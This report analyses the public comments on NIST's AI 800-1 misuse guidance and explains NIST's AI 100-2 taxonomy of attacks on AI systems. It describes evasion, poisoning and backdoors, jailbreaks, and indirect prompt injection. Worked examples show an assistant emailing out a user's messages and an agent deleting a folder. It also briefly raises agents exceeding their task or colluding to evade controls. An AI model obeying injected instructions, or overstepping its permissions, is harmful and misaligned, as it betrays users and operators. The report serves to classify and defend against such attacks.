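Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor most of its use, recall copies or stop users from removing its safeguards. In the first draft, AISI advised developers to increase access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed", and it listed releasing the weights as one way of increasing access.

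SIIA considered this extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one. It feared that people would expect companies to reduce the possibility of harm to zero, even though each company would set its own risk tolerance. The AI Alliance argued that several practices assumed that developers could withdraw a model, monitor its use or control its behavior after release. It also argued that the objective on model theft made little sense for a model that its developer gives away, and might imply that models ought to be closed.

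The AI Alliance argued for openness partly on safety grounds. Outside researchers can examine an open model for weaknesses and may learn things that also apply to closed models. Organizations can also use an open model without sending their data to another company, and a wider choice of models reduces the power of a few large developers. The AI Alliance still accepted that open developers have responsibilities, and suggested that they red-team a model and train it further before release, publish safety tools and user guides, collect reports of harmful outputs, and pay people who find flaws.

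Schuett and colleagues accepted most of these benefits and agreed that AISI should treat open models differently, but they wanted some of the advice to be stricter. Once a developer releases weights, it can't take them back or keep them away from terrorists and authoritarian governments. Schuett and colleagues recommended that developers assess risks more extensively and consider other forms of release before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. They also recommended that developers not publish the weights of a model more capable than every existing one.

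These positions mostly concern different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. The invented company in the previous section estimated that its model would add $40 million a year in cybercrime harm without safeguards and $12 million with them. If the company published the weights and attackers removed the safeguards, the harm could approach $40 million. But if an equally capable model were already free to download, publishing another might add almost nothing. The AI Alliance's argument is therefore strongest for models less capable than those already available, while Schuett and colleagues' recommendation concerns a model that is more capable.

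This is why marginal risk mattered so much to supporters of open models. SIIA and the AI Alliance cited a July 2024 report on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another agency in the Commerce Department. The NTIA had used marginal risk to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) wanted AI 800-1 to be consistent with that report, and Stanford HAI wanted developers to remain free to release open models unless there was evidence of marginal risk.

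In the first draft, AISI asked how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources", including other models. In the second draft, it named this comparison marginal risk and made it more prominent by including it in the statement of scope and the advice on risk assessment.

The first draft already limited protection against theft to cases "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk". In the second draft, AISI moved this qualification into the title of Objective 3 with the words "if necessary", and added that only some models need careful storage. The AI Alliance had wanted AISI to say that the objective applies only to proprietary models, but AISI did not do so.

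AISI changed Objective 5 more substantially. It removed the advice to increase access "only when" risk is adequately managed, and now asks developers to base their decisions on the available safeguards and how well they work. It also added advice that open developers can follow, to maintain a way of learning about misuse and work with the platforms that host the weights. The new advice resembles the AI Alliance's proposal for collecting reports of harmful outputs.

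AISI did not adopt the proposed limit on publishing the most capable models. It kept its warning that a developer has few options once the weights are public, and suggested offering a model as an online service first. The Center for Data Innovation had asked for guidelines tailored to both open and closed models. AISI added advice on open models in several places but did not write a separate set of practices for either kind.

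### Who is responsible along the supply chain

AISI addressed both drafts mainly to a model's initial developer. The AI Alliance argued that the developer can't foresee every use. For example, summarizing a restaurant's lunch menu and summarizing threats from a terrorist organization are the same technical task, but the consequences of an error are very different. The business that builds the finished product knows which use it intends. The AI Alliance therefore wanted AISI either to cover everyone involved or to limit the developer's duties to the risks the developer is best placed to reduce. Otherwise, it warned, developers would have to micromanage their customers.

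SIIA also wanted guidance for the whole chain and pointed out that NIST had taken this broader approach in AI 600-1, its profile for generative AI.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society gave two reasons why a developer's assessment may not hold for a customer's product. First, the tests may measure the wrong thing for that product. A model's tendency to agree with users could be a reasonable sign that it can manipulate them, but it matters little in an app that sets reminders. Second, customers may change the model. Further training can weaken its safeguards even if the customer uses harmless data and doesn't intend to weaken them. Customers can't allow for this unless the developer warns them, so the two groups wanted developers to explain how fragile their safeguards are and help customers find tools for testing.

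Schuett and colleagues thought AISI should keep its focus on the initial developer but expand that developer's duties. The developer would consider whether to restrict how customers modify the model and set up a channel for both to report misuse. It might also choose cloud companies that check who their customers are before allowing large training runs.

In the second draft, AISI added a section with advice for eight other groups. It suggests, for instance, that platforms hosting models set terms of service that reduce misuse, and that businesses adapting a model review all seven objectives if necessary. AISI also revised the first draft's statement that developers "in some cases" shared "influence" with a partner such as a cloud company. The second draft says they "in many cases" may share "responsibility" with others further down the chain. This was a clear move toward what SIIA and the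 AI Alliance had requested.

But AISI did not explain how to divide the responsibility. Suppose a business trains an open model further on its customer emails and unknowingly weakens the model's refusals, and a criminal then uses the new version for fraud. The original developer could have warned the business, the business could have tested the model again, and the hosting platform could have removed it. The second draft has advice for all three but none on which should have acted first, so each could reasonably have expected another to do so.

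The Institute for Security and Technology warned in its letter on the second draft, *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), that AI agents would make liability even harder to assign. When many agents act on the results of one another's decisions, the link between what the original deployer intended and what eventually happens weakens. The think tank asked AISI to add this to its list of challenges.

### Thresholds and stronger duties

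AISI dropped its request that each developer define risk thresholds, though several groups had wanted it to keep or improve the request. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the thresholds in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) as a sign that AISI had used recent safety research.

Schuett and colleagues supported thresholds but wanted releases to depend on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm, such as a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $1 billion. A *capability threshold* depends on what a model can do and what protection is adequate. For example, a company might withhold a model that helps beginners complete a certain laboratory procedure unless specified safeguards are in place. Evaluators can test for that ability, whereas any estimate of the yearly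 chance of a $1 billion attack would be mostly guesswork. Schuett and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

They also wanted stronger duties for developers of the most capable models, which they proposed to identify by the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. These developers would adopt a company-wide safety framework and prepare a safety case before each release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already prepare them. A safety case requires the developer to explain why its test results justify a release, which a checklist of tests does not.

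Developers of less capable models would follow a lighter version of the guidance. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding narrow ones. They thought few of these models, if any, posed serious risks. Applying the same demands to all would have burdened many companies for little benefit.

The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society worried instead that AISI seemed to want developers to set thresholds too early. Before training, a company doesn't know what its model will be able to do, how useful the model will be or how well its safeguards will work. The two groups wanted developers to revisit their thresholds as they learned more. They also wanted a record of how each company weighed risks against benefits, because a company may exaggerate the benefits when it wants to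 release a model.

In the second round, however, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked companies to decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Developers could largely satisfy both requests by setting a limit early and publishing their reasons whenever they change it.

The best arguments against stronger duties concerned their side effects. SIIA warned that companies might delay or avoid releases if public reports exposed them to lawsuits, and that attackers could learn what to try from detailed reports. The AI Alliance argued that heavy demands would discourage responsible developers while less responsible ones carried on, and noted that small companies find it hardest to pay for compliance. By contrast, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) particularly welcomed the emphasis on transparency and on access for researchers.

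AISI made the developer's duties lighter in several places.

| Provision | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | Identify a level of misuse risk that the organization considers unacceptable | Match expected abilities to appropriate mitigations |
| Before developing a more dangerous model | Compare its predicted risk with the organization's tolerance | No separate practice |
| Last resort in Appendix B | Change the plan, "or else not develop the model at all" | Change the plan, including a delay if necessary |
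| Practice 7.2: purpose of sharing information | "to promote accountability" | "to advance the science of AI safety" |
| Practice 7.3: what to report | "incidents and hazards" | "misuse incidents" |

The new Practice 2.1 contains half of what Schuett and colleagues had proposed. It connects abilities to mitigations but sets no threshold at which a developer must have those mitigations or withhold the model. AISI did ask developers to record the "procedure and criteria" they use to choose mitigations, which partly meets the request for more openness about how companies make decisions.

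The change to Practice 7.2 affects more than its stated purpose. In the first draft, AISI wanted the people who received a company's information to be independent of its development and release decisions and to have the power to hold the company to account, for example by publicizing its failings. The second draft drops both conditions. It also removes the word "hazards" from Practice 7.3, even though Schuett and colleagues had asked AISI to also encourage reports of near misses.

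AISI also expanded the formal process for handling employees' and contractors' concerns to include concerns from the public, and asked companies to keep an internal record of possible deficiencies in their risk management. It added physical security to the developer's plans, as Schuett and colleagues had suggested. It did not add safety cases, and it mentioned the safety commitments companies had made in Seoul in 2024 only as something transparency reports could follow.

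### Which risks belong in the guidance

AISI's first draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (false output presented as fact). The Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society considered this a serious mistake, partly because people can deliberately misuse a model to discriminate. They cited an experiment in which researchers got around models' safeguards and obtained responses to a request for a video game that rewarded violence against minorities.

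They also argued that AISI couldn't separate discrimination from the harms it did cover. Sexual images made without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ people, and automated filters for training data often remove images of LGBTQ people at a higher rate than other images. If a tool for detecting abusive images has a similar flaw, it may work worst for some of the people who need it most, and the developer wouldn't find out without checking for bias.

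The argument for a narrower document is that one set of practices cannot cover every risk well. In the second round of comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that a document covering every type of risk would be impractical. It noted that planning ahead, testing before release and monitoring afterwards help with many other harms, but it still wanted developers to manage those harms using NIST's other guidance.

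The Center also thanked AISI for making the document's limited scope more explicit. AISI did so in one respect, by describing its subject as deliberate harm "to public safety or national security". But it made the exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination harder to see, because it replaced the sentence that named them with a general statement that the document does not cover all important risks. AISI also removed "deception and obfuscation" from its opening list of misuse scenarios, although the phrase is still in the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

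Other groups wanted guidance on harm that involves no malicious user. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for future work on accidents and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Center for AI Policy made a similar request in both rounds and proposed a separate document in the second. A separate document seems better, because threat profiles start from a person's motives and resources, and harm from a misaligned model may involve no such person.

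The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that AI 800-1 address part of this problem by treating the model itself as a possible insider threat. AISI already recommended protection against human insiders, such as an employee who steals a model. An agent with permission to work on a company's systems might go beyond its task or cooperate with other agents to get around controls. The institute acknowledged that research on this was at an early stage.

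AI agents can contribute to misuse even when a person is behind it. The Center for Data Innovation asked AISI to address misuse that spreads through networks of agents. Schuett and colleagues recommended monitoring what an agent does to its surroundings as well as what it writes, and having agents identify themselves to the services they use. AISI added no recommendation about agents to its objective on monitoring.

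#### Biological models and accidents

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought AISI had focused on the wrong models for the worst biological risks. A language model can explain existing knowledge, but specialized biological models are more likely to help someone design a new pathogen. The center asked AISI to cover the largest of these models and to mark which practices apply to them. The second draft did neither, so the center repeated both requests. Schuett and colleagues had also suggested that parts of the guidance might suit biological design tools.

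AISI could reasonably respond that advice for chatbots doesn't always transfer to models trained on DNA or protein sequences. NIST had also asked for information on the safety of chemical and biological models in October 2024, as the Johns Hopkins center acknowledged. The center wanted AISI to refer to any resulting guidance. It also wanted developers to test how much a language model can help beginners use the specialized models, because those are hard to operate. AISI mentions the specialized models only briefly in its biological appendix.

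The second draft is inconsistent about accidents. AISI excludes accidental harm from the draft's scope, but suggests in the biological appendix that organizations may consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. The Johns Hopkins center wanted more emphasis on such accidents, because far more people use models for legitimate research than for attacks. For example, a scientist might follow a model's instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

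### How far the comments explain the changes

Several groups said the second draft reflected their advice. The AI Alliance reported that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for Democracy & Technology said AISI had included several themes the center had raised, and the Center for AI Policy said some changes were "aligned with our earlier feedback". When NIST announced the draft, it credited the respondents as a group and did not say which comment had led to which change.

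The record can't show that any single submission caused a revision. At least four groups asked for more attention to the rest of the supply chain, so that section can't be credited to any one of them. AISI may have emphasized marginal risk because of the comments, because of the NTIA's report, or because its staff already favored the idea. The new appendices are harder to trace, since President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had since given AISI a more detailed assignment. More specific matches between comments and revisions, such as the additions on physical security and undeveloped safeguards, are better evidence of influence, though they could also be coincidences.

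AISI met some requests only in part. In its comments on the first draft, the policy institute IAPS recommended reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's life from before training to the analysis of incidents. AISI kept the original order and added a diagram linking the objectives to stages of development. The Institute for Security and Technology then objected that these stages overlapped and did not match how companies build and use AI. It proposed seven narrower stages, starting with data collection and ending with monitoring and maintenance.

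Respondents in the second round also asked for new provisions:

- The Institute for Security and Technology drafted a Practice 6.6, under which developers would study the misuse they had failed to detect and improve their methods. AISI had weakened its existing advice on this slightly, from assessing detection systems "continually" to doing so "periodically".
- The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted developers to monitor use through anonymized, combined data wherever possible, instead of reading users' conversations indiscriminately. It also asked AISI to explain what each recommended record was for, since a report for the public needs a different form from an internal file.
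- The Center for AI Policy asked companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns in good faith, and to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse.
- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted AISI to specify which mitigations suit which level of harm.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a partnership of scientists and engineers, also submitted a comment in this round, *EBRC Response to 2025-00698 (90 FR 3798) Request for Comments* (2025). As of December 2026, NIST has not published a revision that answers any of the March 2025 comments.

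## How NIST classifies attacks on AI systems

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AML), AI 100-2, deals mainly with people who attack the model itself, for example by making it give wrong answers or reveal secrets, while AI 800-1 deals with people who use a working model to harm others. The two documents overlap on jailbreaks, because someone who wants to misuse a model often has to get past its safeguards first.

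NIST wrote the taxonomy to create a shared vocabulary, because security engineers and machine-learning researchers sometimes use different words for the same thing. An engineer would call the theft of a model's weights a breach of confidentiality, while researchers in adversarial machine learning (AML) call it a privacy attack, even if it exposes nobody's personal information. In the 2025 edition, Hamin and colleagues say a common language should inform later standards and practice guides. They report that a search in July 2024 found more than 11,000 papers on AML since 2021.

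NIST leaves out ordinary computer attacks, such as breaking into the server that runs a model, and failures that happen without an attacker. It describes defenses for each class of attack but does not recommend how much risk an organization should accept.

### The five dimensions

NIST classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

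| Dimension | Main options |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive, such as a spam filter; generative, such as a chatbot |
| Stage | Training; deployment |
| Goal | Disrupt availability; violate integrity; compromise privacy; enable misuse (generative systems only) |
| Capabilities | Control over training data, the model, its source code, its inputs or outside material that it reads; permission to send it queries |
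| Knowledge | White-box (full); gray-box (partial); black-box (little or none) |

An attack on *availability* keeps other people from having timely and reliable use of a system. An attack on *integrity* leaves the system running but makes it produce what the attacker wants. An attack on *privacy* reveals restricted information to the attacker, such as details about the model or people in its training data. An attack that *enables misuse* gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

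Knowledge and capability are separate because an attacker can know every weight of a published model but be unable to alter the copy that a bank uses. White-box attacks assume an unusually well-informed attacker, but they are useful for testing a system's worst-case performance.

A defender needs to classify attacks along several dimensions because different attacks can have the same result. Two criminals might both get a fraudulent email past a spam filter, one by rewording the email and the other by planting misleading examples in the filter's training data. Cleaning the training data could stop only the second attack.

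### Attacks on predictive systems

#### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a finished model misreads it. The model and its training data stay as they were. If a model *f* gives the correct answer *y* for an input *x*, an evasion attack is a change *d* that meets two conditions:

‖*d*‖ ≤ *e* and *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*

Here ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change and *e* is the largest size allowed. For images, researchers usually set *e* low enough that a person would still recognize the original. In a targeted attack, the answer must meet a stricter condition, *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

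The size of a change depends on the measure. If an input consists of three numbers and the attacker changes them by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, then:

- the ℓ₀ measure counts the altered numbers, which gives 2
- the ℓ₂ measure is the ordinary distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5
- the ℓ∞ measure is the largest single change, 0.4

A limit of 0.45 would allow this attack under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ₂. A claim that a model resists changes up to a certain size therefore means little unless it specifies how size is measured.

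Tiny changes to an image can reverse a classifier's answer. A simple classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and answer "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Changing one pixel by 0.02 moves the total by only 0.0002. But if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, each in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. An image that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the classifier no longer answers "stop sign". Deep neural networks are more complicated, but in 2013 researchers found that small changes could make them misclassify images too.

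White-box attackers can calculate which changes matter most, while black-box attackers can learn this from the model's answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries using recent methods. Black-box attackers can also exploit *transferability*, the tendency of an attack designed for one model to work on another.

The formula suits images better than other inputs. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and an altered computer program still has to run. Real attackers also often ignore the size limit. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring images.

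Hamin and colleagues classify these cases as evasion, even though a mask is a large change. NIST's class is therefore broader than the formula, and a face recognition system could resist every change up to *e* but still wrongly accept a man wearing a wig.

#### Poisoning

A poisoning attack happens during training. The attacker usually controls part of the training data, but may instead control the model's parameters or the code that trains it.

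| Subtype | What the attacker controls | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | The model becomes worse at almost everything |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data, often without its labels | The model is wrong about a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and inputs after deployment | The model misbehaves when an input contains a trigger |
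| Model poisoning | The model's parameters, or updates to them | Any of the above |

In an early example of availability poisoning, from 2008, researchers attacked a spam filter by putting long runs of words from legitimate messages into emails that the filter would learn to treat as spam. The filter then began to block legitimate mail, which made it useless. The filter's owner would probably notice such an attack, because accuracy falls.

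A backdoor is harder to notice. In the first such attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model gave the researchers' chosen answer for any image with the patch. If no image in the owner's test set has the patch, the model can score as well as a clean one.

NIST uses the term *clean-label* for poisoning attacks in which the attacker cannot choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit a suspicious file to a service that collects malicious software, but the file's label comes from antivirus programs. Clean-label attacks generally require more poisoned examples than attacks that control the labels, but they are more realistic.

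Model poisoning is a particular concern in federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant sends updates to a central server, so a compromised participant can send harmful updates.

Few outsiders can influence a model's training, so poisoning is difficult in practice. The real cases in the 2025 edition all involve systems that kept learning from material the public supplied. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify the family.

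#### Privacy

Privacy attacks usually require only permission to query a finished model. NIST describes four main types:

- *Data reconstruction* recovers the content of individual records from a model or from published statistics.
- *Membership inference* determines whether a particular record was in the training data.
- *Property inference* reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from one demographic group.
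- *Model extraction* recovers information about the model's design or parameters.

Whether a record was in the training data can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the whole record. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a neighbor's record was included reveals the neighbor's diagnosis.

In one common form of membership inference, the attacker uses a model's error on a record to guess whether the record was in the training data, since models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on. A standard measure of error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A record with *p* = 0.99 has an error of about 0.01, and one with *p* = 0.70 has an error of about 0.36. If the average error on training examples is 0.05, the attacker guesses that the first record was in the training data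 and the second was not. These guesses can be wrong, since a model may also make a small error on an easy record it has never seen.

Attackers often use model extraction to prepare for another attack. Once they have reconstructed enough of a model, they can plan evasion attacks with almost white-box knowledge of it.

Some attacks on deployed models also affect availability. In an *energy-latency* attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use far more computing time and electricity than normal, which slows it down for everyone.

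### Attacks on generative systems

Many of these attacks also apply to generative models, but two differences make new attacks possible. One company often trains a model that others adapt and build into products, which gives an attacker more places to interfere. People also control a generative model largely by writing to it, so text can serve as an attack.

#### Supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker controls something that a developer gets from elsewhere. NIST concentrates on training data and ready-made models because tampering with them exploits how machine learning works.

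Developers collect much of their data from the public web. A published dataset may be only a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its content. In the 2024 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 0.001% of a large, unfiltered dataset caused targeted failures. That would be 10,000 examples in a dataset of one billion.

An attacker can also publish a complete model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that some backdoors remain after whoever downloads the model trains it further, even if that training is meant to make it safer.

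#### Direct prompting attacks

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and controls what the model receives as a request. The attacker may want to:

- jailbreak the model
- extract its *system prompt*, the hidden instructions from the company that built the application
- recover private material from its training data or from documents it has received
- misuse the tools it can operate, such as a connection to a database

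NIST uses *direct prompt injection* only for cases in which the user's text overrides instructions from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. Under this definition, a jailbreak of a model with no system prompt would be a direct prompting attack but not an injection.

Hamin and colleagues attribute manually written jailbreaks to two weaknesses. The first, *competing objectives*, is a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The second, *mismatched generalization*, occurs when a request takes a form that the model can handle but that its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language. Other attackers use software to search for effective prompts, or use another model to write them.

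An attacker who can retrain a model can remove its refusals, and then doesn't need a clever prompt to get around them. NIST calls this kind of retraining *fine-tuning circumvention*. It requires control of the model. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model has this control, and some companies provide some of this control through a paid training service.

#### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a resource that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and puts instructions in it. The attacker does not interact with the model directly, and the person harmed is often the legitimate user.

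The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, with no separate channel to mark the user's request as a command and the web page as information. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database treats a website visitor's text as a command.

Indirect prompt injection can serve several goals:

- *Availability:* the model performs a long, pointless task before answering, or stops using its search tool.
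- *Integrity:* the model gives a false summary, hides certain sources, recommends a fraudulent product or carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.
- *Privacy:* the model sends the user's emails or uploaded files to the attacker, or persuades the user to reveal something.

An injection can also spread. If an email assistant obeys a malicious message that tells it to send similar messages to everyone in the user's address book, other assistants may read those messages and do the same.

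### Classifying a web page with hidden instructions

To illustrate these dimensions, suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize a supplier's web page. The assistant can read websites and can also read and send the employee's email. An attacker has added instructions to the page, hidden from people but visible to the assistant, to send recent emails to an outside address. The assistant sends the emails, then gives the employee a normal summary.

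| Dimension | Classification | What follows for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative, working as an agent | Decide which tools the assistant needs, because bad text can lead to a harmful action |
| Stage | Deployment | Control what the assistant reads and does while running; screening its training data for planted examples would not help |
| Goal | Privacy, by way of an integrity violation | Protect the emails, for example by requiring the employee's approval before anything goes out |
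| Capabilities | Control of a resource | Treat the text of web pages as untrusted; the attacker has no account to suspend |
| Knowledge | Black-box | Do not rely on keeping the model's weights or system prompt secret |

The row on capabilities shows why several measures that companies use against jailbreaks don't work here. Checking users' identities, watching for suspicious accounts and banning offenders only work if the attacker is a user, and in this case the only user is the victim.

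The company could instead divide the work between two models, an approach NIST mentions. One model would read the web page but have no access to email. It would pass only a few fixed items, such as the price and delivery date, to the other model, which does have access. An instruction to send emails would not fit into any of these items. However, the assistant could no longer pass on other useful information from the page.

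Changing one fact in this example can change the classification. If the employee had typed the same instruction to get at a colleague's emails, it would have been a direct prompting attack, and the company could have investigated the employee's account. If the text had affected the model because a developer included the page in its training data, it would have been data poisoning, and the developer would have been better placed to prevent it. If the hidden text had only made the assistant praise the supplier, the attack would have violated integrity without compromising privacy, so limits on sending email would not have stopped it.

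### How the editions differ

NIST has worked on this classification since at least October 2019, the date of its draft report IR 8269. The March 2023 draft of AI 100-2, by Oprea and Vassilev, replaced that report, and NIST took comments on the new draft until the end of September. NIST has since published two full editions, which differ in several ways.

| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
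| Goal specific to generative AI | Abuse | Misuse |
| Name for attacks by the user | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting, with injection as one kind |
| Capabilities against generative AI | Include control of source code | Include control of the model instead |
| Malicious code in model files | A subsection of its own | No subsection |
| Agents | One item in a list | An item in a list and a short section |
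| Documented real attacks | No separate sections | Sections on evasion and poisoning |
| Attack index | None | 23 numbered attacks |

The 2025 edition replaced the term "abuse" with "misuse" and changed the definition. In the 2024 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues defined abuse as repurposing a system to achieve the attacker's own ends, such as producing hate speech. Under the 2025 definition, the attacker has to get around a technical restriction. A criminal who uses a model with no safeguards to write malicious software would fit the older category but not the newer one. The newer definition separates the taxonomy's subject more clearly from that of AI 800-1, since this criminal has not attacked the model.

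NIST also changed the categories of some attacks. For example, indirect injections that send users to fraudulent websites moved from abuse in the 2024 edition to integrity violations in 2025, because the system is working against its own user.

The 2025 edition is also narrower in scope because it no longer covers malicious model files. Some model file formats can run hidden code when someone opens them. This is a serious danger, but it is an ordinary software flaw unrelated to how a model learns. A company that uses only the 2025 edition to list its risks could miss it.

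#### The attack index

The index, new in 2025, gives each attack a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Vassilev, the lead author, said in a presentation that the numbers allow precise references to attacks and defenses. A buyer could, for instance, ask a vendor how its product handles NISTAML.015 instead of asking whether it is "secure against prompt injection", which could mean the direct or the indirect kind. Vassilev also expected the numbers to help companies build products that check compliance and to help universities design courses.

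The index needs corrections. The text numbers two entries on indirect injections against availability .016 and .017, but neither is in the index. Fine-tuning circumvention has no number. In June 2025, NIST acknowledged on its web page for the 2025 edition that there was an error on the page where the index begins, and said it would address it in a later revision.

#### The November 2026 draft

SP 2400-102, the draft successor by Hamin and four co-authors, concentrates on agents but still classifies attacks by type of method, stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST says the draft has a new index of attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one.

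The 2025 index had no entries for agents. Anyone recording that an attacker had hijacked an agent would have had to use the number for indirect prompt injection, which also covers a chatbot that gives a bad summary. The two need different responses, because a person can ignore a bad summary but may be unable to undo an agent's action. A separate index for agents allows more precise references. Its contents may still change, since NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026.

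### Where the categories strain

NIST's dimensions work best when one attacker takes a single action at one time. Backdoor poisoning takes two steps, because the attacker tampers with the training data and later supplies an input with the trigger. Hamin and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input. A defender can therefore intervene at either stage, but a record that lists only "training" would omit the option of intervening when the input is supplied.

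The line between training and deployment is also less clear for newer systems. NIST defines poisoning as an attack during training, yet the 2025 edition uses "knowledge base poisoning" for planting a document in a collection that a finished model searches, and classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. An agent with a memory raises a similar problem. It might read a malicious instruction, save it in its notes and act on it days later. The effect lasts, as with poisoning, but the model's parameters have not changed, so someone would have to delete the instruction from the notes instead of retraining the model.

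Some terms also overlap. The glossary defines a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, but the main text also lists jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection. The index puts "supply chain" at the same level as availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, although it describes how an attacker gets in rather than what the attacker wants.

The numbering is not consistent. Model poisoning has three numbers, depending on whether it affects availability, affects integrity or comes through the supply chain, but indirect prompt injection has one number that appears under three goals. An attack can also fit more than one number. The email theft in the example above would fit both .015 and .039, which covers attacks that compromise connected resources. If one company recorded both numbers and another recorded only the first, their totals would not be comparable. Compliance products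 built on the index would need a rule for which numbers to record.

#### Agents that instruct other agents

Systems with several agents are harder still to classify, because one agent's output becomes another's instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines agents broadly enough to include systems with several sub-agents and software that coordinates them.

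A hypothetical company has a research agent that reads websites and an operations agent that manages files. A malicious page contains an instruction to report that a folder is obsolete. The research agent passes this report to the operations agent, which deletes the folder. The attack on the research agent is an ordinary indirect prompt injection. But the operations agent never processed the page. It received the report from another agent that it had good reason to trust, and a filter that checks only web pages would not examine that report.

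The attacker's capability is also hard to state. The attacker controlled only one web page, but used it to influence the research agent's output and, through that, the operations agent's actions. If the company records only "resource control", it may protect the research agent but overlook its connection to the operations agent. A fuller record would list each step, with the source of the instruction and the permissions of the agent that followed it.

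The classification also requires an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA use "control incident" for significant actions that break an operator's rules when neither the operator nor an adversary directed them. If the research agent had wrongly decided by itself that the folder was obsolete, and its request had led to a deletion that broke the company's rules, the deletion could have been a control incident rather than an attack. The operations agent's log might look the same in both cases. Investigators would have to trace the request to its origin to decide which guidance applied, so the company would need to keep records of what each agent read and sent.

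### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

Many security teams already use other catalogs, such as ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the nonprofit research organization MITRE. ATLAS contains case studies and describes techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It groups the techniques by tactic, meaning the purpose a technique serves during an operation, such as reconnaissance, gaining access or removing data. Hamin and colleagues draw on ATLAS for several of their examples, including the VirusTotal incident.

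OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks for applications that use large language models. The list is much shorter than NIST's taxonomy and includes weaknesses that do not require an attacker. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first, but it also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions or independence than it needs, and "misinformation", which covers false statements that a model produces by itself. NIST excludes mistakes of that kind from adversarial machine learning (AML).

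An investigator of the stolen emails could use ATLAS to set out the attacker's steps in order, from preparing the page to collecting the emails. The application's developer could use the OWASP list to identify two problems, the injection and the assistant's unnecessary freedom to send email. NIST's dimensions cover what the attacker controlled and which property of the system failed, which makes them more useful for comparing attacks or writing a standard. They are less useful for finding the design mistake, because NIST classifies what attackers do, and it was the company that gave the assistant too many permissions.

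## Why NIST says defenses against these attacks lack guarantees

NIST lists defenses alongside the attacks in its taxonomy, but warns that those defenses guarantee little. When it announced the 2024 edition, NIST described existing defenses as "incomplete at best". Vassilev added that some theoretical problems in securing AI "simply haven't been solved yet", and that anyone who claimed otherwise was selling snake oil.

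In the 2025 edition, Hamin and colleagues explain the warning by contrasting machine learning with cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that some methods are secure under certain conditions, but nobody has such proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Researchers have also begun to prove limits on how well some popular defenses can work. Many defenses are therefore "empirical and limited in nature". Developers adopt them because they seem to work, but a new kind of attack may defeat them.

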